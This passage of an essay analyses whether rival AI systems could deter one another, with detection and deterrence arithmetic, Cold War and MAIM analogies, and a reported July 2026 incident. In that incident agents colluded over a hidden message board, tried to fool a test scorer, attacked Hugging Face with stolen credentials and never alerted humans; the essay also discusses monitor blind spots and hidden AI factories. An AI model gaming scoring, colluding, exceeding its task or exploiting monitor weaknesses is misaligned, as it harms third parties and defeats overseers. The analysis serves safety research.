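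Supporters of mutual checking want to create an attacker's dilemma, in which an AI that needs many steps to take over must stay hidden at every step, while the other AIs need to notice only one. If a takeover requires 20 steps and the others have an independent 10 percent chance of noticing each, the chance that they notice at least one is about 88 percent. Bigger plots are also easier to notice, as the security writer Richard Bejtlich pointed out in 2009.

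For an attacker that weighs its own gains and losses, cheating pays only if

chance of escaping detection × gain > chance of detection × penalty

If an AI could gain $100 million by cheating undetected but would lose $300 million if other AIs caught it, cheating is profitable on average only when the chance of detection is below 25 percent.

In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell study covert adversaries, participants who will break the rules but don't want the others to find out. They consider people who don't trust one another but want to calculate something together from private data, such as the winner of an auction. Some older methods for doing this work only if everyone follows the rules. Others protect against participants who will do anything, but are usually too slow to use. Aumann and Lindell's assumption about how participants behave falls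 between these two.

The method guarantees that honest participants will detect any attempt to cheat with at least a certain probability, called the deterrence factor. In the basic version, one participant prepares two scrambled copies of the calculation, and the other opens one at random to check it. Someone who tampers with one copy has a 50 percent chance of being caught. Using ten copies raises that chance to 90 percent. The least demanding version takes only about twice as much computation as a method that is secure only if everyone follows the rules.

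This is encouraging for mutual checking, because it suggests that random inspections can deter cheating without repeating all of another system's work. But Aumann and Lindell could prove their guarantee because a calculation has exact rules, and nobody has an equally exact definition of cheating for an AI that runs a port. Their guarantee also allows some cheating to succeed. An auction house might accept a one in ten chance of missing a cheat, but people could not accept those odds for a takeover of the world.

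### Ten monitors with one blind spot

Suppose ten AI monitors each catch 30 percent of violations. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss a violation is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent, so together they catch 97 percent. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a violation falls in a blind spot all ten share. They then catch only 78 percent (0.8 × 97 percent).

The last two columns of the table show how many times larger than the penalty the gain must be before cheating pays.

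| Monitors | Caught if independent | Caught with a 20% chance of a shared blind spot | Gain needed if independent | Gain needed with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 24% | 0.4 times the penalty | 0.3 times |
| 5 | 83% | 67% | 5 times | 2 times |
| 10 | 97% | 78% | 34 times | 3.5 times |
| 20 | 99.9% | 80% | 1,250 times | 4 times |

A shared blind spot weakens deterrence much more than it lowers the detection rate. Suppose an AI could steal $10 billion worth of computing power and would lose $300 million if the monitors caught it. With ten independent monitors, an attempt would lose it about $9 million on average. If the monitors might share a blind spot, it would gain about $2 billion on average. Adding more monitors would hardly help, because the table's last column never rises above 4.

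Even this may be too hopeful, because it assumes the attacker doesn't know when the monitors share a blind spot. An AI trained in much the same way as its monitors might be able to guess what they would miss. It could then wait for a chance to attack with little risk of being detected.

False alarms are another problem. If each of the ten monitors wrongly flags one harmless action in a hundred, together they flag about 10 percent of harmless actions. Requiring two monitors to agree reduces this to 0.4 percent, but also reduces the share of violations they catch from 97 to 85 percent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) lists cascade failures among the dangers of interactions between many AI agents. Monitors that reacted automatically to one another's alarms could turn one mistake into a widespread shutdown.

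### Proving it and acting on it

A monitor that detects cheating may be unable to prove it to anyone else. In Aumann and Lindell's basic model, the honest participants know that someone cheated but cannot prove it to a judge. *Calling Out Cheaters* describes an improved method that gives them a certificate they can publish as proof, and a dishonest participant cannot forge one to frame someone innocent. Rival AI companies would need something similar, since each would have a commercial reason to accuse the others.

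Doubt about who is responsible for an attack can encourage everyone to attack. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2018) models a defender who has only uncertain evidence about which of several potential attackers struck, and who is worse off after retaliating against an innocent one. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too, because suspicion shifts to the first and makes it safer for the rest to attack.

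The other systems must also be able to act on what they find. Suppose ten independent monitors catch 97 percent of violations, but the systems stop and punish the culprit in only half of the cases they catch. The chance that a cheat suffers the penalty falls to 49 percent, and cheating is worthwhile on average even if the gain is slightly smaller than the penalty. If the cheat can win before anyone reacts, the penalty doesn't matter.

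### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents worked together when they could have restrained one another. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must attack a program through one particular flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible, and many of the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on a shared message board. In about five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

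The agents spent most of their effort on fooling the program that scored the test. They thought it would check how they had obtained their answers, although OpenAI had not turned on that check. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 percent took part.

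The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, describes one agent that called the attack malicious and refused to join. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. According to Platformer, METR's search found three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, but none did. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a one percent chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would do so would have been about 1 in 170,000.

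The agents developed ways to check one another, but mostly to keep the joint effort running smoothly. Agents could veto a plan or ask the others to hold off. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and then went ahead. After some cases of mistaken identity, agents began signing messages cryptographically so that others could verify the sender. Rival AI systems would need such tools to trust one another's warnings, but the tools also helped these agents cooperate against people's wishes.

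The incident also casts doubt on the idea that collusion has to be profitable. METR found that agents usually helped their "peers" without asking for anything in return, and some ran experiments for the group that could ruin their chances on their own task. Many of those agents thought they had already failed. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This fits the formula for cheating, since a penalty doesn't deter an agent with nothing to lose. But other agents helped when they still had something to lose, so penalizing each agent separately might not have stopped them.

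OpenAI had received an earlier warning. Agents had been using another message board in June, and on 4 July the size of the activity gave it away, as Bejtlich would have predicted, when their heavy traffic caused an outage that led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some of its tests, replaced the affected system and resumed on 7 July. Agents were exchanging messages again within a day. Early on 12 July, many of them stopped running, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Detecting the activity in early July achieved little because OpenAI's response was inadequate.

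### What copies reveal about rivals

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident is therefore strong evidence that having copies of the same model watch one another is not enough to make a system safe. It also shows that two different models can cooperate, although both came from the same company. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which may explain part of their behavior.

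METR ran into the same problem when it investigated. The roughly 1,300 records were so long that METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, and the model's analysis often reflected the point of view of the agent under review. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. An AI-generated assessment suggested that this might be less worrying than it seemed because the other agents had approved it. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but could not rule them out.

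A rival company's model might have been a more independent reviewer, but a developer may not want to show its secrets to a competitor's AI. People who want independent checks would have to solve this problem too, perhaps by letting an outside body run the rival's model on secure computers.

Whether rival systems would expose one another is an open question. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found differences between companies' models when it reviewed 122 test runs of seven models. It found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*. The actions came from only ten runs, so these figures are a poor guide to how often each model misbehaves. AISI's *Incident Report* states that the testers had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safety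 filters.

Rival systems also seem to share some habits. METR notes that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin, AI safety researcher Abram Demski warned that companies train their systems alike. He added that contaminated training data has already made one AI act like another. Demski didn't say how similar today's models are, and differences in how companies train them could still matter.

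A better test would put agents from several developers in the same environment, give them a chance to cheat together, and offer them an easy way to report it to a human. The Hugging Face incident tested none of this, because no rival developer's AI took part. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the incident a major warning shot.

### Dividing the gains

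In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden raised a more serious worry that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably work together to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. They would not need similar goals, as long as each expected to get more by joining than by staying out.

A commenter called GideonF replied that one of the AI systems might do better by siding with people. If three systems plotted to share the future equally and had a 90 percent chance of success, each could expect 30 percent of it on average. People could offer one of them 80 percent in return for help against the other two. Accepting would be better for that system if it had more than a 37.5 percent chance of receiving the 80 percent.

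Thane Ruthenis answered that people could not enforce such a deal or check that it was genuine. In Ruthenis's view, the superintelligence would betray them once they were no longer useful, and any tools it gave them to verify its promises would contain hidden flaws. Finnveden agreed that his own argument was "not a slam dunk," but doubted that humanity would credibly offer an AI such a large share.

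Ruthenis's answer is persuasive if the AI is much more intelligent than everyone who might check its work, but less so for systems near human level, because experts could inspect those systems' tools with help from rival systems. Conspiring AIs would also have to trust one another, since two of them could turn on the third after defeating humanity. They might avoid this if they are better than people at verifying one another's promises, or if each is strong enough to punish a betrayal, but neither is certain.

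People could also offer a smaller deal, in which an AI exposes a plot in exchange for protection and a reward. If ten systems were plotting and each had an independent 10 percent chance of accepting, the chance that at least one would accept is about 65 percent. The plotters would therefore have reason to keep their number small, which would leave them with fewer resources.

### Outnumbering the misaligned systems

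Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, is more hopeful. He argues that aligned AIs could greatly outnumber misaligned ones, so a misaligned AI would have to hide from, and perhaps fight, a much larger group of AIs that were helping people.

The number of copies matters less than the number of independently trained systems. If one company supplies a million copies of a misaligned model, all of them may act against humanity. If ten developers each supplied a tenth of the world's AI, and the alignment of each developer's system did not depend on the others, one misaligned system would not make the other nine misaligned.

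| Chance that each system is aligned | At least one of ten is aligned | At least six of ten are aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | almost 100% | 97% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 38% |
| 20% | 89% | 0.6% |

One aligned system may be enough to expose a plot, but defeating the plotters may require most systems to be aligned. If alignment usually works, ten systems are safer than one on both counts, which supports Karnofsky. If it usually fails, ten systems would still probably include one that warned people, but people would need some other way to stop the rest. If all ten share the same faults, they are no safer than one.

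Outnumbering an attacker helps only if the defenders can also act. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025), written for the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, points out that defenders have to obey laws that attackers can ignore. A misaligned AI could break into computers, spend stolen money and manipulate people, but a security company's AI could do little outside its clients' systems. A police AI might have to wait until the attacker had broken a law in its jurisdiction, and an army that acted abroad might start a war. The owner of the dangerous AI might also deny that it was dangerous, or even want it to take over.

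Waiting for a court to authorize a response could give a fast-growing attacker a decisive head start. Governments could give defensive AI wider powers in advance, but those powers could threaten people too. Operating legally also gives defenders some advantages, such as money they can spend openly, public trust and help from the authorities.

Winning in a single field such as biological weapons could be enough for a takeover, as otto.barten and Martin note, so a short attack might avoid most of the monitors. Monitors would therefore have to watch the fastest routes to a takeover most closely, even though a long, complicated plot would be easier to detect.

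### Building beyond the rivals' sight

Seth Herd, who fears disaster if obedient AI has many owners, doubts that mutual checking would work for long against superintelligence. He imagines self-copying factories, which a superintelligent AI might put underground or in space, where rivals could not monitor them. Threats would not deter the AI if no retaliation could destroy all of its copies.

His objection weakens the basis of the attacker's dilemma, because rivals cannot punish what they cannot detect or reach. But the AI would first have to move machines to a hidden site, and rivals could watch for rocket launches, large excavations and purchases of advanced manufacturing equipment. If a hidden factory doubled its output every month, rivals who found it after three months would face 8 times its original output, compared with about 4,000 times after twelve. Rivals would have to find nearly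 every such site early, which may be impossible if a superintelligence can start with a few small machines.

In a comment on otto.barten and Martin's report, Herd calls defenses of this kind a stopgap that might make people safer for months or years. He suggests the stopgap could last if AI systems near human level agreed that a superintelligence would threaten them all, and helped people prevent anyone from building one. The systems would then be enforcing a ban, much like the monitors in a treaty.

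### How much power mutual checking needs

AI systems that check one another can be equally powerful. One can even have a lead, as long as the others are able and willing to resist it together. How many can safely be misaligned depends on the offense-defense balance. Suppose there are ten equally powerful systems. If a dollar of defense offsets a dollar of attack, six aligned systems can hold off four misaligned ones that collude. If defenders must spend three dollars for every dollar the attackers spend, eight can hold off two, but seven cannot hold off three. If they must spend ten dollars, nine cannot hold off even one.

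Each monitor also needs some power over its rivals, including access to their records and a way to have their computers shut off. The monitors' owners could agree to this without any of them dominating the rest. But in a group of ten, nine systems that can reliably overcome the tenth have a decisive advantage when they act together, and they could also use it against people. People would need to keep control of the monitors' electricity and communications, and divide that control among several countries so that no single government could use the whole group for its own purposes.

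## Deterrence from the atomic bomb to AI projects

AI systems that restrain one another would depend partly on threats of punishment. Nuclear-armed countries have relied on such threats since 1949 because none of them can block a large attack. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had the bomb, and its behavior in those years is the closest thing we have to a historical test of a dominant guardian.

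### The American monopoly

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. Between those dates, American leaders could try to stop every rival from building the weapon, by agreement or by force.

Governments first tried to control the bomb by agreement. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer largely shaped, concluded that inspecting national nuclear programs would not be enough, because the plants that serve reactors can also make material for bombs. It proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. Countries could still do safe work, such as medical research. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so if one government seized those on its territory, the others would know at once and would have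 plants of their own.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented an amended version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in June 1946. He added swift punishment for any country that broke the rules, and permanent members of the Security Council could not veto that punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones once the system was working.

The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out controls, with the veto intact. It had few allies in the United Nations, so without a veto an American-led majority could have decided whether it had cheated and how to punish it. The Baruch Plan would also have let foreign inspectors into a closed country. The Soviet Union would have had to accept controls while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would have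 kept the knowledge of how to make them. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945 and might have rejected any plan that stopped it. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

A few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused. American leaders had several reasons not to. The United States had about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, and it knew little about where Soviet nuclear work was done. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected as many as 2.7 million deaths, but did not expect the bombing alone to make the Soviet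 Union surrender or to stop its army from overrunning western Europe. American intelligence also thought there was more time, because it considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Many Americans also thought an unprovoked attack would be wrong, and President Truman said in 1950 that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

A monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon was therefore not a decisive advantage. A superintelligent guardian might be able to find hidden laboratories and disable them without killing millions of people. But its owners would still have to decide to attack countries that had not attacked them, which Truman's government would not do even to keep the bomb from Stalin.

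### How peace held without a defense

Three features of the Cold War made deterrence possible even though neither superpower could protect its cities.

There were few nuclear powers, so each could study the others and negotiate with them. A government could usually tell where a missile came from. And from the 1960s, both superpowers had weapons in submarines and hardened silos that would survive a surprise attack. If a country has 1,000 warheads and a first strike destroys 95 percent of them, it can still hit 50 cities. The attacker would have to destroy more than 99.5 percent to get that number below five, and would have to be confident of doing so before attacking. A country can therefore deter a rival with many more weapons, provided enough of its own survive.

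Governments have never relied on deterrence alone. Terrorists might not fear retaliation, so governments have tried to keep bombs from them mainly by guarding plutonium and enriched uranium. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries have also promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections of their nuclear materials. These controls depend on bombs requiring scarce materials, so they would not work for the bomb Bostrom imagined, which is made of glass and metal.

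Attempts to replace deterrence with a missile shield failed. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to make nuclear missiles obsolete. The United States spent about $30 billion on it in ten years without deploying a shield. The Soviet Union had roughly 10,000 long-range warheads, so even a shield that stopped 99 percent of them would have let 100 through. No proposed shield met the test that Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze set in 1985, that expanding a defense must cost less than building the missiles needed to overcome it. If a shield failed this test, the other side could cancel each improvement by building more missiles or cheap decoys.

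Luck may have helped too. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system signalled five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) call it a statistical near-certainty that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run, and warn that its success so far has made people complacent.

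The record is too short to show how safe deterrence is. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year since 1949, the chance of getting through 77 years without one would have been about 46 percent. With a yearly risk of 2 percent, that chance would have been about 21 percent, and with a yearly risk of 4 percent, only about 4 percent. The absence of nuclear war is good evidence against a yearly risk of 4 percent or more, but it is compatible with a yearly risk of 1 percent, which would probably lead to war within a century.

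### Why the middle can be the worst place

If states can coexist despite having weapons that nobody can block, a stronger offense does not always make them worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, uses a model to show why states fare worst when offense has only a moderate advantage.

In their model, two identical states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. The loser of a war disappears, and the winner takes everything and no longer needs arms. When one state attacks and the other defends,

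attacker's chance of winning = *m*A / (*m*A + D)

where A is the attacker's arms, D is the defender's, and *m* measures the advantage of offense. If *m* is 3, a defender needs three times the attacker's arms for an even chance.

The table applies their formulas to invented values. Each state has resources worth 1 per period. The issues they dispute are worth 0.2 per period, and each state values the other's territory at 0.5. The winner of a war loses 0.1, and each period counts half as much as the one before. Two states that shared the disputed issues equally and bought no arms would each have a welfare of 2.2.

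| *m* | Attacker's chance with equal arms | Outcome | Share of resources spent on arms | Welfare of each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | Peace | 0.5% | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 33% | Peace | 3% | 2.15 |
| 1 | 50% | Peace | 8% | 2.04 |
| 1.2 | 55% | Peace, barely | 18% | 1.85 |
| 1.5 | 60% | Both attack | 41% | 1.44 |
| 3 | 75% | Both attack | 32% | 1.53 |
| 10 | 91% | Both attack | 14% | 1.71 |

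As offense gets stronger, states have to spend more on arms to deter an attack. Above an *m* of about 1.2, no amount of spending prevents war. Once deterrence fails, states arm most heavily when offense and defense are nearly balanced, because extra arms make the most difference there. Starting from equal forces, an attacker who adds 10 percent raises its chance of winning by 2.4 percentage points when *m* is 1, but by only 0.8 points when *m* is 10. When offense is overwhelming, attacking matters more than having the larger army, so states spend less. Wars also tend to end sooner. In a more elaborate version of the model, war is a series of operations, and fewer of them end in stalemate when offense is stronger.

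Bressler and his co-authors give the example of Japan, where warlords fought for more than a century because none could conquer and hold large territories. New weapons and better organization then let three leaders unify the country, and a long peace followed.

This is weaker support for a dominant guardian than it may seem, because the welfare figures for war average the outcomes of a state that wins everything and one that gets nothing. The model also assumes that the winner's rule causes no further trouble, which leaves out lock-in. Bressler and his co-authors themselves caution that leaders have often started wars they wrongly expected to win quickly, and they think a voluntary federation is better than conquest.

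Their model also explains how nuclear weapons can keep the peace without helping the defender. If the winner's losses from war are large enough, even certain victory is not worth it. With the values in the table, neither state would attack a defenseless rival if those losses exceeded 0.35 per period. Retaliation can inflict such losses, but only if the victim's weapons survive. A technology that could destroy all of those weapons in a first strike would prevent the losses and make conquest attractive again.

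### Threatening the project instead of the country

Some strategists fear that superintelligence would be such a technology. It might find a rival's submarines or build a missile shield that worked. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes a form of deterrence that would act before anyone had superintelligence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, if a state tried to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and states would not try because they would expect this.

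According to this argument, a state that alone had superintelligence could probably overpower everyone else, and its rivals could not trust its promises. A state that lost control of a superintelligence would also endanger its rivals. Rivals therefore have strong reasons to stop such a project, and they have the means. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that the most advanced AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of equipment in data centers too large and hot to hide easily underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and chip supplies are easy to interrupt.

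A state would start with spying and covert sabotage. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers, and finally threats against other targets. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect this arrangement to stay stable on its own. They want governments to tell each other what would provoke an attack, build data centers far from cities, and allow inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

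In most arguments for a dominant guardian, the guardian is needed to stop cheap attacks. Under MAIM, cheap attacks prevent anyone from becoming dominant. If a $100 million operation could disable a $10 billion data center for a year, a state with a much smaller AI industry could hold back the leader. This also makes protecting AI projects dangerous, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening them in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. The superpowers similarly limited missile shields in 1972.

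MAIM deals with states. Against terrorists, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend spreading technology where defense has the advantage and restricting it where offense does. Governments would encourage wide use of AI that repairs software and limit access to AI that can design a pandemic virus. As with Buterin's program, technologies that can help either side, such as tools that find software flaws, are hard to classify.

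### Would superintelligence end nuclear deterrence?

If nuclear retaliation would still work against a superintelligent state, its rivals would have much less reason to sabotage it. James Fearon, a political scientist whose work Bressler, Trager and Dafoe built on, contributed a chapter on this to RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. An attacker has to find nearly all of a country's missiles, because a small share of them is enough to retaliate.

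Rendall and his co-authors are less confident. They compare people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to fire in a crisis.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney give several reasons to doubt MAIM. One is that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, so neither may be able to gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a short lead could grow very quickly once AI did all the research. Kokotajlo and Davidson had the same disagreement over Buterin's defenses.

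### Where to draw the line

Deterrence requires the other side to know what it must not do. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest drawing the line at fully automated AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors without human help.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, argues that this is almost the last moment when anyone could react. A state could also approach the line in small steps. If AI's share of the research grew by five percentage points every three months, it would rise from zero to 100% in five years, and no single step would look like grounds for an attack. Rendall and his co-authors think that AI which writes code for AI developers may already be an early stage of the process. A government also cannot simply ban the relevant skills, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too.

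Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can work without exact limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country seems to want to test that threshold. This is a fair point about deterrence in general, but while everyone would notice a power grid failure, a company could automate the last part of its research without outsiders knowing.

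Speed makes the problem worse. Abecassis thinks the step from automated research to superintelligence might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and that governments could agree on an earlier limit if it proved too fast. Suppose spies need three months to discover that the step has begun, and a government needs two more to decide and act. Sabotage would then come a month before superintelligence if the step takes six months, but a month after it if the step takes four.

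Barnett and Scher suggest lengthening this interval, which they call breakout time, by dismantling some data centers and chip factories. States could also agree not to put data centers in bunkers or submarines. Abecassis would put the limit on advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power, which outsiders can see more easily. That would protect people better, but it would delay many of AI's benefits and require threats against a project years before it became dangerous.

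### What rivals can see

Rivals can count chips and data centers, but those counts are not enough to judge an AI project fully. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed much less equipment than its American competitors. Satellite photographs do not show better algorithms. Rivals would also have many places to watch, since the United States has at least a dozen companies developing advanced AI, many of them with several sites. A large secret project can surprise even a country that is looking for it, as the failure to foresee the Soviet bomb in 1949 showed.

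Mistakes in the other direction could start a war. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in a given year that a rival is making a bid for superintelligence. Suppose also that spies would detect a real bid 90 percent of the time, but would raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. About two-thirds of alarms would then be false. Yet a government that thought missing a real bid was more than about twice as bad as a needless attack would do better to attack after every alarm. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence more would act on weaker evidence.

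Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, which would reduce such errors. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it needs the inspections to detect. The state would have to threaten other targets instead, which would look like blackmail. Barnett and Scher add that AI projects would need an awkward level of security, strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let foreign governments spy on and sabotage them.

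Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Governments would indeed spy on each other and fear surprises without it. But under MAIM, states would also prepare to attack and accept such attacks as legitimate, which could make a mistaken attack more likely. Whether MAIM reduces the danger depends on whether the alternative is an unrestrained race or a negotiated limit.

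### Delaying a project is not stopping it

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of terrible punishment after an attack, while MAIM relies mostly on the threat of making the forbidden project fail, so it works best if sabotage is nearly certain to succeed. Abecassis doubts it would be. Developers save copies of their work and can return to the last good one. The Stuxnet cyberattack probably affected only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. If sabotage put 11 percent of a developer's chips out of action and progress slowed in proportion, a 12-month project would take about 13 and a half months. In war games Abecassis has observed, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept going.

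A state that expected sabotage to delay its AI project by a few months might well take the risk for a chance at world domination. Rivals would then have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, and MAIM would turn into a more dangerous kind of deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, might choose less risky methods, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. They also note that MAIM does not depend on identifying the saboteur, since a state that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it. These replies support MAIM as a way to gain time, but they do not show that it would stop a well-protected project.

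Sabotage has a mixed record of stopping nuclear programs. Barnett and Scher list its use against Germany's program in the Second World War and later against those of Iran and North Korea. North Korea still built a bomb, and sabotage was only one of the reasons Germany did not. Unlike Germany and Iran, China and the United States have nuclear weapons with which they could retaliate if their AI projects were sabotaged.

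### Attacking a nuclear power

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program before it produced a bomb, but decided against it even though China was far weaker. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and his co-authors think a government might take that risk again if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly. Taiwan adds to the danger because China claims it and it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

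Better computer security protects hospitals and banks, but it could also make sabotage of AI projects more violent by pushing rivals toward using missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, rivals could threaten them only with physical attacks.

The political scientist Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND object that threatening to sabotage another country's AI is "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja call it self-defense, because a bid for total dominance is itself coercive. Each government would probably see its own conduct as self-defense. An American company might think it was curing diseases while Chinese officials thought it was building a weapon. Because the same research could do both, Jervis's security dilemma would apply especially strongly.

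*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the American and Chinese choices as a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but if the countries choose only once, both choose sabotage. In this model, mutual sabotage results from a failure to cooperate, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of it will lead to cooperation. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, so they have more reason to cooperate than players who meet once, unless one of them expects to win so completely that it will never have to deal with the other again.

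In Barnett and Scher's judgment, a sabotage regime carries a high risk of war, medium risks of losing control of AI and of harmful lock-in, and a low risk of misuse by terrorists. By their ratings, it is less dangerous than an American project to dominate AI but more dangerous than the international halt they favor. Their most important criticism of the regime is that two states could stop threatening each other and still build a misaligned superintelligence for profit.

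Other critics want to make countries harder to defeat rather than AI projects easier to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on what stabilized the Cold War. They recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. These proposals are closer to protecting missiles in submarines than to bombing the other side's factories. They would be much less provocative than MAIM, but a country cannot ride out an attack by a superintelligence strong enough to overcome all its defenses.

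### When there are too many to deter

Deterrence gets harder as the number of armed parties grows, partly because the number of pairs that could fight grows faster. Two countries form one pair, nine form 36, and a hundred form 4,950. If each pair had an independent 0.1 percent chance of war each year, the yearly chance of at least one war would be 0.1 percent with two countries, about 3.5 percent with nine, and over 99 percent with a hundred. Real countries do not fight at random, and most pairs have no reason to fight, but every new nuclear power adds rivals who must understand one another's threats.

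Having more suspects also makes it harder to know whom to punish, especially after a virus or a computer attack, which, unlike a missile, may have no visible starting point. Barnett and Scher conclude that people would have to block attacks by suicidal terrorists rather than deter them.

MAIM avoids some of this difficulty because a saboteur has to find the project, not work out who carried out an attack. But saboteurs must find every project. If spies have an independent 95 percent chance of detecting each one in time, they will catch both of two projects about 90 percent of the time, but all of 50 projects only about 8 percent of the time. MAIM is therefore better suited to superintelligence that requires enormous data centers few states can afford. If a small company could build one on ordinary computers, states would have to watch nearly everyone, which would require something like Bostrom's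 surveillance system.

### The power deterrence requires

A state can deter a stronger one as long as its own weapons would survive an attack. France has a few hundred nuclear warheads and Russia has thousands, but if Russia attacked France, France could destroy Russia's largest cities in retaliation.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires each participating state to be able to find and damage a rival's largest AI projects and to control the companies on its own territory. It does not require the ability to conquer anyone. The United States tried to control the atomic bomb through an authority that could overrule every country. Under MAIM, each major power could block the others' bids for dominance without an agreement, though negotiated inspection of chips would make doing so less dangerous.

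Countries unable to carry out sabotage would have no such veto. If the United States and China were the only countries with one, they could let each other's AI projects advance while stopping everyone else's, and the rest of the world would depend on the two continuing to distrust each other. If one of them then protected its data centers well enough to finish a superintelligence, the other would lose its veto when it most needed it.

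## Plan A and joint control of AI chips

Governments that fear a race to superintelligence could agree to slow down instead of threatening to sabotage each other. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China reach such an agreement. *AI 2040* calls the proposal Plan A because it is "a recommendation, not a prediction." In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

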